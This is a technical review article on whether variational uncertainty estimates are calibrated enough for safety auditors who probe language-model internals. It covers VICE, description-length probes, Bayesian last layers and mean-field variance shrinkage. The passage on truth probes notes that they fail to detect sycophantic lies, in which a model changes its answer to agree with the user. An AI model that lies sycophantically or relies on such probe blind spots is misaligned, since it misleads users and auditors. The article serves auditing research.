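# Can variational uncertainty estimates be trusted when auditing what a neural network represents?

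## What a variational interval says, and what calibration means

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents internally. Their findings are usually claims about a fitted quantity, for example that a direction in the network's internal state tracks truth, or that a unit responds to deception. Some methods also estimate the uncertainty of the claim, and some of these use variational inference, a fast approximation to Bayesian inference that replaces a hard integral with an optimisation problem.

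Uncertainty estimates matter most to safety auditors, who examine a model, here including its internals, to judge whether it is safe to train further or deploy. An auditor can reasonably act on a stated "95%" only if the method is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies they describe. Variational inference is much older than large language models, and most of what we know about its calibration comes from statistics and from Bayesian deep learning, which studies neural networks whose weights have probability distributions instead of single values.

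### From a statement to a weight

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examines whether language models internally represent the truth or falsehood of short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, each list has 8,192 entries. An auditor might ask whether the activations at layer 33 represent "this statement is false".

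The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a concept from activations. A typical one computes

p(false) = σ(θᵀx)

where x is the list of activations, θ is an equally long list of weights, θᵀx multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers call a direction or a single unit a feature when they take it to stand for a concept.

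In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes at layer 33 of that Llama model, using about 1,200 labelled statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied. The probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on held-out statements of the same kind. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, so it depends only on the order of the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. A probe for falsehood could give 0.51 to every false statement and 0.49 to every true one and still have an AUROC of 1, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

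Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the directions, and training pushes most of the coefficients f to zero. A researcher then names each feature by looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is large. Both the dictionary and the coefficients are unknown, and either could be given an uncertainty estimate.

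To see where an interval comes from, suppose the auditor fixes one direction in advance, records each statement's position s along it, and fits a single weight: p(false) = σ(w·s). If w is zero, position along the direction carries no information about falsehood. The auditor starts with a prior, p(w), a distribution over the values that seem plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed labels D if the weight were w. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over w once the data are in:

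p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If it runs from 0.8 to 1.6, the auditor can report that each unit of movement along the direction multiplies the odds of falsehood by between 2.2 and 5.0. This interval lies well above zero. If the correct interval instead ran from −0.2 to 2.6, it would include zero, and the auditor could not tell from the same labels whether position along the direction is related to falsehood.

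Ordinary probes already have an implicit prior. Bajwa and Poesio fit theirs with a penalty on large weights, and the penalised solution is the peak of the posterior under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The ordinary fit discards the posterior's width. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) keeps it, fitting Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before, separately for questions the model got right and got wrong. The prior has a large influence in a full-sized probe. Ying and colleagues found that their activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Along the remaining directions, the labels hardly constrain the weights, so the posterior stays close to the prior the analyst chose.

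### Approximating the posterior

The denominator, p(D), is hard to compute. Statisticians call it the evidence, and it is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible w. A computer can quickly approximate this integral for one weight by summing over a grid, but for 8,192 weights, even a grid with ten points per weight has 10^8,192 points, which is too many to sum.

*The Language of Uncertainty*, a thesis chapter on Bayesian neural networks, gives Bayesian linear regression as an example of a model whose integral can be solved exactly. The logistic function in a probe is enough to prevent an exact solution, and richer models are harder still. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, work through a simple clustering model in which the evidence splits into separate integrals. Each can be solved, but there are Kⁿ of them, one for each way of assigning n data points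 to K clusters.

Variational inference gives up on the exact answer. The analyst picks a family of simpler distributions q(w), and an optimiser looks for the member closest to the posterior. That member is the variational posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E[log q(w)] − E[log p(w | D)]

where both averages run over values of w drawn from q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In this form nobody can compute it, because p(w | D) contains the unknown evidence. Blei and colleagues therefore write the posterior as p(w, D) / p(D), with p(w, D) standing for likelihood times prior, and expand:

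KL(q‖p) = E[log q(w)] − E[log p(w, D)] + log p(D)

The last term does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

ELBO(q) = E[log p(w, D)] − E[log q(w)]

which involves no evidence term at all. Rearranging gives log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p), so the quantity can never exceed the log of the evidence; hence its name, the evidence lower bound. It also equals E[log p(D | w)] minus the KL divergence from q to the prior, a trade between fitting the labels and staying near the starting assumptions.

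The gap between the ELBO and log p(D) would show how good the approximation is, but log p(D) is unknown, so a high ELBO does not show that the approximation is good. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) adds that the ELBO's scale is uninterpretable, so there is no threshold above which the result can be trusted.

The order of q and p matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The averages run over q, so the penalty is large where q puts probability but the posterior has little, and small where the posterior has probability that q leaves out. Blei and colleagues accordingly say that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior's variance.

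The most common family is the mean-field approximation, which treats every unknown as independent of the others: q(w) = q₁(w₁) q₂(w₂) ⋯ qₘ(wₘ). It is appealing because it needs few parameters. For a probe with 8,192 weights, a mean-field Gaussian needs 16,384, a mean and a variance for each weight. A Gaussian that also records how the weights vary together needs about 33.6 million for its covariances alone. But a mean-field posterior cannot represent correlations between weights, even when the data imply strong ones. *The Language of Uncertainty* traces the approach in neural networks to Hinton and Van Camp in 1993 and suggests that the loss of correlations may be why it often worked badly in practice.

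Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates the same posterior by sampling. In its simplest form, the algorithm starts at some value of w, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that depends on the ratio of p(w, D) at the new and old values, so it never has to compute the evidence. If it runs long enough, the chain visits each region of w in proportion to its posterior probability, and the analyst reads intervals off the visited values. Variational inference has no such guarantee, but it is usually much faster. Blei and colleagues recommend variational inference for very large data sets and quick exploration, and MCMC for small, expensive data sets where the inferences have to be precise. A probe fitted to a thousand labelled statements and used to make a deployment decision seems closer to the case for MCMC.

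Ensembles are a rougher alternative that is popular in deep learning. Researchers train several models independently, typically on the same data but with different random starting weights and example orders, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The procedure doesn't require a prior or posterior, although some researchers interpret the models as samples from an approximate posterior.

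### Three standards for an interval

Suppose the optimiser has finished and the auditor has a 95% interval for w. People who ask whether the interval is good may have quite different checks in mind.

A computational statistician will probably compare the variational posterior with a reference posterior, which is exact or nearly exact and often comes from a long MCMC run. This is the natural test of a numerical method, since the variational posterior is meant to approximate that distribution. The comparison applies to one data set and takes the model as given.

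Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over many repetitions, but researchers disagree somewhat about what to repeat. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, draw the true value from the analyst's prior and the data from the analyst's model. Exact posteriors pass this test automatically. A stricter test fixes the true value, redraws only the data, and requires good coverage at every possible true value. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, show that the first guarantee, which averages over the prior, can fail when the prior differs from the process that generated the parameters, while the stricter guarantee holds under any such process if the model of the data is right. They write for psychologists, who often adopt priors for convenience, but their warning also applies to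 probes. Bajwa and Poesio took their penalty strength from an earlier study of deception probes, which is a sensible way to set a hyperparameter but hardly expresses a belief about the weights.

Labelled outcomes provide a more practical check, because they do not require the true value of w, which cannot be looked up for a real network. The auditor collects the statements that the probe rates about 80% likely to be false and counts how many are actually false. Over many statements, these yes-or-no labels can show that a rating of 0.8 is miscalibrated, but they cannot directly check an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 around it, because no label reveals a statement's underlying probability. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a comparison of clinical prediction models, could count how many individual 95% intervals contained the right probability only because it had true or pseudo-true probabilities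 to compare with. It treats that check as separate from the calibration of the point predictions.

An interval can be flawless by the reference-posterior standard and still have terrible coverage. Huggins and Miller (2023) give an example in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*. They estimated the mean of 100 numbers with a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1, when the numbers really had a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of zero. Over six fresh data sets, five of the six 95% credible intervals missed the true mean. The intervals came from exact posteriors, which a Gaussian variational posterior would have matched perfectly. They extend about 0.2 either side of the centre, but the centre typically lands about 0.5 from the true mean, so in the long run only about 30% of them would cover it.

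An interval can also be calibrated without being close to the posterior. A method that ignores the data and always returns the central 95% of the prior has perfect coverage when the true values come from that prior, but its interval is far from the posterior's. Predicted label probabilities can likewise be calibrated when the posterior for the weight is wrong. Suppose the one-weight probe has a variational posterior for w centred on zero, and half the statements in the test set are false. Averaged over that posterior, σ(w·s) is exactly 0.5 for every statement, which matches the proportion of false statements. The probabilities are therefore calibrated however wide the interval for w is, even if the true weight lies far outside it.

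Arguments about whether Bayesian intervals are "valid" often confuse these standards. *Conformal Bayesian Computation (2021)* attributes this common confusion to treating Bayesian and frequentist intervals as answers to the same question, when a Bayesian interval is conditional on the observed data and a frequentist interval describes a procedure over many data sets.

### What an auditor may be unsure of

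The posterior for w describes only which weights are plausible given these labelled statements, this prior and this form of probe, and an auditor usually wants to know more than that.

Another concern is whether the finding would hold if the analysis were repeated. In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) distinguish data uncertainty, which is how the fitted model would change with another sample, from procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training. With a correct model and plenty of data, the width of an exact posterior tracks how much the estimate would change with a new sample, but otherwise it may not. Huggins and Miller prove that two valid 95% intervals from independent data sets must overlap at least 90.25% of the time, yet many pairs of their exact posteriors had essentially no overlap.

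Random choices in training matter more for some interpretive models than for others. A penalised logistic probe has one best solution, so refitting it to the same activations changes nothing. Bajwa and Poesio also used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. They trained it from three different random seeds and averaged the scores. An SAE and the network under audit also depend on their seeds. Variational inference often describes only the region around one solution and omits others that training might have found. Ensembles capture this procedural variation, but Jiménez and colleagues show that an ensemble whose members all train on the same data set misses the variation between data sets. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on uncertainty.

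The auditor may also doubt that the probe is the right kind of model, since it might be detecting something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of simple statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the model assigned to the text. When "not" was inserted into the same statements, the correlation was −0.63. A probe that had learned to detect probable text would look like a truth detector on the plain statements but tend to misclassify the negated ones. Training it on more plain statements would narrow the interval around its weights without correcting the mistake.

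Other work on language models suggests that this doubt is serious. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes that reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. The AUROC fell as typos, odd word order or translation made the text less like the model's training data, even though they retrained the probes on the altered statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes generalise markedly worse when a task needs even a few more steps of computation. The layer-33 probes of Ying and colleagues were near-perfect on the kinds of truth they were built for, but dropped to about 0.55, close to guessing, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Training on all the domains together restored high scores, so a direction that worked on all of them existed,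 but the narrower probes had found others. A variational posterior over those probes' weights would have described the uncertainty around the directions they did find.

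## Interpretability methods that report variational uncertainty

Only a few interpretability methods fit a variational posterior, and they use it for different purposes. In VICE, a method from cognitive science, the posterior determines how many dimensions of meaning a researcher reports. In description-length probes, it contributes to a score for how easily a probe can learn a concept from activations. In variational Bayesian last layers, it makes a classifier's predicted probabilities less extreme where the weights are uncertain. Among other proposals, variational SAEs put a distribution over an SAE's coefficients, Bayesian ablation puts one over the choice of units to switch off, and Gaussian process probes put one over a probe's entire function.

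The papers that introduced VICE, description-length probes and variational last layers test prediction, stability and, for last layers, the calibration of predicted labels. None of their main experiments tests the coverage of intervals for the weights.

### Counting the dimensions behind similarity judgments

Suppose people see pictures of a suit, a flamingo and a car and have to choose the odd one out. Most would probably choose the flamingo, because the other two are man-made. With enough of these choices, a researcher can try to infer which properties people use to compare objects. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, do this by giving each object a list of non-negative weights, one per dimension. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. For three objects i, j and k, the probability that a person groups y and z together and leaves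 out the third is

p(y, z) = exp(S_yz) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "man-made", and the suit has weights (0, 1), the flamingo (1.5, 0) and the car (0, 1.5). The suit and the car then have a similarity of 1.5, the other two pairs have a similarity of zero, and the model predicts that people will choose the flamingo as the odd one out 69% of the time. In practice, the researcher fits the weights first and names each dimension afterward by looking at which objects score highly on it.

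The largest data set in the paper, THINGS, has about 1.5 million human choices about 1,854 objects. Each object has an unknown weight on each of 44 dimensions, for a total of about 82,000 weights. The variational posterior is a mean-field Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. During training, the algorithm draws each weight from its Gaussian, replaces negative draws with zero, and adjusts every μ and σ to improve the ELBO.

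Most objects have nothing to do with most dimensions, and the prior reflects this. It is a "spike-and-slab" mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero:

p(x) = π N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²_slab)

The narrow spike pulls irrelevant weights towards zero, while the wide slab allows large ones. By default, the spike has a standard deviation of 0.25, the slab has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have equal probability. Muttenthaler and colleagues searched for better values by checking predictions on held-out choices. The defaults lowered accuracy by at most 0.015, so they concluded that performance is fairly insensitive to the prior. Although the predictions change little, the widths of the posteriors could still depend a good deal on the prior.

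The widths determine which dimensions survive. Since negative draws count as zero, the posterior probability that a weight is above zero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. An object counts towards a dimension if this probability is at least 0.95, which happens when μ is at least 1.645 times σ. The procedure is also meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of counted objects that do not belong, at 5%. After training, the researcher deletes every dimension with five or fewer counted objects, a cut-off that Muttenthaler and colleagues borrowed from studies in which people list the properties of objects. The researcher stops training when the number of dimensions that would survive this cut-off has not changed for 500 passes through the data.

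A posterior that is too narrow would lead the researcher to count objects that do not belong to a dimension. Suppose a weight has a mean of 0.2 and a reported standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that it is above zero is then 0.977, so the object counts. If the correct standard deviation were 0.2, the probability would be 0.84, and the object would not count. The error hardly matters for a broad dimension such as "animal", which would keep hundreds of objects either way, but if a dimension has only six or seven counted objects, one or two doubtful ones determine whether the researcher reports it.

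A Gaussian may have the wrong shape here. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the exact posterior for a weight may have one peak near zero and another further out, and a Gaussian can describe only one of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that posteriors become Gaussian with unlimited data under certain conditions, that a Gaussian is convenient to compute, and that a single peak provides one representative value per weight. Their paper also proves a bound on how far the error rate on new choices can exceed the training error rate, but the bound applies to a fixed embedding made from the means and does not include σ.

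Checking the widths against an exact posterior would be difficult because the order of the dimensions is arbitrary. Swapping two dimensions changes neither the similarities nor the prior, so the exact posterior gives every ordering equal probability. Averaged over all orderings, the suit would have the same chance of a positive weight in every dimension, and the pruning rule would give the same result for each one. The rule works only because the Gaussian covers a single ordering, so a fair test would have to restrict the exact posterior to that ordering too.

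Muttenthaler and colleagues did test prediction and reproducibility, mostly by comparing VICE with SPoSE, an earlier method that finds a single best embedding and prunes it with an arbitrary threshold. On the full THINGS data, the two methods predicted held-out choices about equally well (63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE, with an estimated ceiling of 67.3%). VICE predicted better than SPoSE when both were trained on only 5% or 10% of the data. They also ran each method from 20 random starting points and called a dimension reproducible if its average correlation with its best match in the other runs was above 0.8. On THINGS, VICE kept an average of 44 dimensions (87% reproducible) and SPoSE kept 52 (81% reproducible). The gap was largest on a small data set of 36 foods, where VICE kept 5 dimensions (87% reproducible) and SPoSE kept 16 (63% reproducible).

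This is good evidence that the pruning rule removes unstable dimensions. It is weaker evidence that the 0.95 in the rule is an accurate probability, because a rule with the wrong probabilities could still rank the dimensions sensibly and prune the worst. All 20 runs also used the same human choices and the same prior, so they would tend to share any error from either.

### Treating an image classifier as a participant

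VICE becomes an interpretability method when the choices come from a network. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, applied it to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. They then sampled 20 million of the roughly 2.3 trillion possible triplets of photographs. In each triplet, they treated the pair whose activations had the highest dot product as the most similar and the remaining photograph as the odd one out. They fitted one embedding to these choices and another to 4.7 million human choices about the same objects.

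The network's embedding had 70 reproducible dimensions and the human one had 68. The network's dimensions captured 84% of the variance in similarity between images. Mahner and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each dimension from the original activations with an R² above 0.75, so the dimensions are closely tied to what the layer computes.

They concluded that the network represents images mainly by how they look, while people represent them mainly by what they mean. Two raters sorted the dimensions into visual ones, such as round, green or stringy, semantic ones, such as food or technology, and mixtures of the two. Semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding, while the network's dimensions were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same pattern. Many of the network's dimensions looked like human ones at first, but a direct comparison suggested that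 they only approximated the human ones and responded less consistently to the relevant property.

Moderate errors in the posterior widths would probably not overturn the finding of a visual bias, because it depends on the make-up of the whole set of dimensions, and adding or removing a few marginal ones would not reverse it. Such errors could much more easily overturn a claim that the network has exactly 70 dimensions, or that it lacks a particular one.

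It's also less clear what the uncertainty means for a network than for people. VGG-16 always gives the same answer for the same three photographs, but the embedding model assumes that choices are partly random. The width of the posterior therefore depends on that assumption and on how many triplets the researchers sampled. They could narrow it by sampling more, but that would not necessarily recover the 16% of the variance that the embedding misses. Researchers can generate as many new choices as a test needs, so they could easily check whether choices to which the model gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Mahner and colleagues assess the embedding by the variance it captures and by how people interpret its dimensions, and do not report a coverage test among these results.

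### Probes that measure description length

A probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to what a network represents, because a large enough probe can memorise labels that the network does not represent in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this with control tasks, in which they gave every word a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov responded by measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations.

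The sender can use a probe to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap. The receiver needs the probe as well, and a complicated probe takes many bits to describe. In the variational version, the sender describes the probe by a variational posterior q over its weights, and the total codelength is

L = KL(q‖prior) + E[−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)]

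The KL term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the other term is the number needed to encode the labels given the probe.

As an example, take the one-weight falsehood probe whose 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 1.6, which corresponds to a Gaussian with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.2. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

KL = ln(1/0.2) + (0.2² + 1.2²)/2 − 1/2 ≈ 1.85

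in natural units, or 2.7 bits. Suppose there are 200 labelled statements and the probe brings the average cost of a label down to 0.6 bits. The labels cost 120 bits and the total is 122.7, compared with 200 bits for sending each label as a plain yes or no. Halving the standard deviation would raise the cost of the weight to about 3.6 bits, because the sender would have to specify it more precisely. In this scheme, uncertainty about a weight is a discount on the cost of sending it.

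The codelength is simply the ELBO with its sign reversed, in bits. Since log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q‖posterior), it follows that

L = −log₂ p(D) + KL(q‖posterior)

The first term is the codelength with the exact posterior. The second is never negative, so a poor approximation can only make the codelength longer. If the exact posterior for two weights is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field approximation adds 1.2 bits, and a thousand such pairs would add about 1,200. The longer codelength makes the concept look harder to extract than it is, whereas an interval from the same approximation would tend to be too narrow and make a finding look more certain than it is. An auditor who wants to show that a concept is easy to extract can therefore trust a short codelength even when the approximation is bad.

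Comparisons between codelengths are less reliable, because one may contain more of this excess than another. Voita and Titov therefore also compute an online code, which needs no posterior. The sender transmits a first batch of labels uncompressed, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. With the same 200 statements, the first 20 labels might take 20 bits, the next 80 might take 0.75 bits each, and the last 100 might take 0.6 bits each, for a total of 140 bits. The online code is shorter for probes that learn from few examples. Its length depends on how the probe is trained and on the batch sizes, but not on any mean-field approximation.

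Their main experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 950,000 words with part-of-speech tags. At the first layer above the word embeddings, a standard probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so the two look fairly similar by accuracy alone. The variational codelength was 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. The online codelengths were close to these, at 96,000 and 515,000. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits to send (267,000 against 163,000).

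Variational training also pruned the probes, which each started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training, the probe for the real tags had 55 and 35 inputs to its second and third layers, and the probe for the random tags had 272 and 260. The probe for the random tags had to be bigger because it had to memorise them word by word.

The codes agree, which suggests that the excess in the variational codelength was modest here, at least relative to differences of this size. It may not be elsewhere. Voita and Titov note that Blier and Ollivier (2018) found that variational codes compressed image labels far worse than online codes did. Voita and Titov speculate that the results differ because the variational methods did.

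In some of the closer comparisons they report, the variational and online codes disagree. One compares ELMo with a copy that has random weights above the embedding layer, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300), which would suggest that training had made the information harder to extract. The online code gave the more plausible order, with 55,000 bits for the trained model and 65,000 for the random one. A looser variational bound for the trained model could explain this, but the variational difference is small, so random variation in training might also explain it.

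Voita and Titov base their case for codelength's reliability on its stability. Across five random seeds, the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers by accuracy changed, while their codelengths stayed well apart. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They do not test the coverage of the posterior over the probe's weights, and they report no interval that would depend on it. The posterior's width is reported only as part of the codelength, a single number that researchers use to decide which layer makes a property easiest to extract and whether a probe's success is due to the network or the probe itself.

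### Bayesian last layers as probes

A variational Bayesian last layer is better suited to an auditor who wants an interval for a probe's weights. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) replaces the final layer of a neural network, usually a linear classifier or regression, with one whose weights have a variational posterior. This layer can be trained together with the rest of the network or on its own after the trained network is frozen. The second option amounts to a Bayesian probe, although the method is meant to improve predictions rather than interpretability.

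If x is the list of activations for an input and S is the covariance matrix of the weights, the uncertainty in the weights contributes a variance of xᵀSx to the input's score. The off-diagonal entries of S, which are the covariances between weights, can change this variance a lot. Suppose a probe has two weights, each with variance 1, and a correlation of −0.9 between them. The variance of the score is 0.2 for an input with activations (1, 1), because the errors in the weights mostly cancel, and 3.8 for an input with activations (1, −1), because they add up. A diagonal matrix with the same two variances gives 2 in both cases, which is too high for the first input and too low for the second.

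Harrison and colleagues use a full covariance matrix for each class in their discriminative version, which works like an ordinary logistic probe. In their generative version, the activations of each class follow a Gaussian whose mean is uncertain. They use only diagonal covariances in this version to reduce computation, and describe this choice as relatively restrictive.

Even the full version leaves out the correlations between classes. In a two-class probe, the labels constrain only the difference between the two classes' weights, so the two sets of weights are strongly correlated in the exact posterior. In a simple Gaussian case with one activation and plenty of data, the best approximation that ignores this correlation gives the difference about twice its correct variance. The interval for the difference, which is the one the auditor cares about, would be about 1.4 times as wide as it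 should be, while the intervals for each class's weights would be too narrow.

Classification has another source of error. Harrison and colleagues avoid random sampling during training by maximising a lower bound on the ELBO instead of the ELBO itself, and they point out that this bound is not tight. The fitted posterior may therefore differ from the best one in its family, which may itself differ from the exact posterior. For regression with fixed features and Gaussian noise, neither error arises, because the exact posterior is Gaussian and the method can recover it.

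Their experiments measure expected calibration error (ECE), the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In one, they trained classifiers on activations from OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With few training examples, both variational versions had a clearly lower ECE than an ordinary small network. In another, they froze an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and replaced only its last layer. The full-covariance version reduced the ECE from 0.107 to 0.063, while the generative version raised it to 0.186 with almost no change in accuracy. The two versions differ in more than their covariance matrices, so the diagonal restriction is only one possible reason for the difference.

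These are tests of predicted labels. Harrison and colleagues plot a 95% region for a toy curve, but in their main experiments they do not count how often such regions contain the truth. They also warn that even an exact posterior for the last layer may be badly calibrated if the assumptions about the data are wrong. Huggins and Miller's example illustrates this problem.

Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, designed a last layer intended to improve both uncertainty estimates and interpretability. It describes each image by a list of non-negative factors and each factor by its weight on every class. Both the factors and the weights have variational posteriors from the Weibull family, which suits positive, skewed quantities. The researchers train the factors together with an image classifier, so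 the layer changes the network it is meant to explain. A coverage test would be difficult because nobody knows the true factors.

### Variational last layers on language models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent uses of these layers on language models have little to do with interpretability. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) uses one to guide a search for good designs, and *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) uses one to express uncertainty in a fine-tuned model's answers. Both adjust the language model while fitting the layer, so the posterior applies to the modified model, while an auditor usually wants to know about the original.

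*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) tests something closer to a probe. Schmaltz froze two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and trained small networks with variational last layers on the language models' final-layer activations. He kept only the predictions to which a small network gave at least 95% probability and checked whether at least 95% of them were right. He was comparing the variational layers with a new method of his own, so he had no particular reason to make them perform as well as possible.

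On film reviews similar to the training data, 99% of the variational probes' confident predictions were correct. On social media posts, which differ from reviews in length and style, the probes made confident predictions in far fewer cases (7% for Phi-3.5 and 12% for Mixtral). Of those predictions, 94% and 96% were correct, respectively, compared with 85% for an ordinary probe on Phi-3.5.

Distinguishing true statements from false ones was harder. Schmaltz trained the probes on statements made from templates and tested them on 245 statements written by a language model. The variational probe for Phi-3.5 was at least 95% confident about roughly 93 of them and got 88% of those right. It made about 11 mistakes, while a calibrated probe would make at most five on average. An ordinary probe did about as badly, at 87%. The variational probe for Mixtral got 94% right, close to the 95% or more expected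 of a calibrated probe.

The probe's mistakes with Phi-3.5 were all false statements that it called true. About 17 of its confident predictions concerned false statements, and it called only 35% of those false. The probe can still be well calibrated, because a stated confidence of 95% describes how often its predictions are right, not how often it catches false statements. But the low detection rate would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for falsehoods, though the estimate is rough with so few cases.

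*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) offers a possible reason for such failures. It argues that variational last layers capture uncertainty only in the final linear step, and so cannot forecast uncertainty properly when data is sparse. This objection is weaker for a linear probe on a frozen model, where the researcher fits only the final step. It does apply to Schmaltz's probes, which had trained layers below the variational one. Their posteriors left out uncertainty about those layers, although a different training run or set of statements might have produced different ones.

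## What theory proves about mean-field variance

VICE and the variational version of description-length probes both use mean-field approximations, which cannot represent correlations between weights. This also changes the variance they report for each weight, and when the exact posterior is Gaussian, a simple formula gives the size of the error. The proofs come from statistics and Bayesian machine learning, and applying them to an interpretability method means assuming that its posterior is close to Gaussian.

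### Why the reported variance is too small

Suppose the exact posterior for a set of weights is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries Σᵢᵢ are the marginal variances, which describe the uncertainty about each weight when the other weights are unknown too. The mean-field Gaussian has its own mean m and a variance vᵢ for each weight. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior splits into a part that depends on the means, which is smallest when m = μ, and a separate part for each variance:

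½ [vᵢ (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − log vᵢ]

Here (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of Σ. Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives

vᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, start from this formula and prove that vᵢ is never larger than the marginal variance Σᵢᵢ. The mean-field posterior has the correct mean, but it understates the variance of at least one weight whenever Σ has any correlations.

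The reason is that vᵢ answers a different question from Σᵢᵢ. If someone revealed the values of all the other weights, the log density of wᵢ would be −½(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢwᵢ² plus terms that are linear or constant in wᵢ. That is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. So the mean-field approximation reports the conditional variance, which is how uncertain the analyst would be about one weight if all the others were known. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the two using the law of total variance:

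Var(wᵢ) = E[Var(wᵢ | other weights)] + Var(E[wᵢ | other weights])

The left side is the marginal variance, and the first term on the right is the conditional variance. The last term is the extra uncertainty about wᵢ that comes from not knowing the other weights. It can't be negative, and the mean-field approximation leaves it out.

If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so the mean-field variance is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The nominal 95% interval extends 0.85 either side of the mean instead of 1.96, and contains only 61% of the exact posterior probability. In linear regression with known noise, the posterior covariance does not depend on the labels, so the interval is too narrow by the same factor whatever the labels are. If the true weights are drawn from the prior, the interval's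 coverage is therefore also 61%.

The error depends heavily on the correlation:

| Posterior correlation | Mean-field standard deviation (exact = 1) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Correct probability that a weight is above zero when mean-field gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 61% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 22% | 59% |

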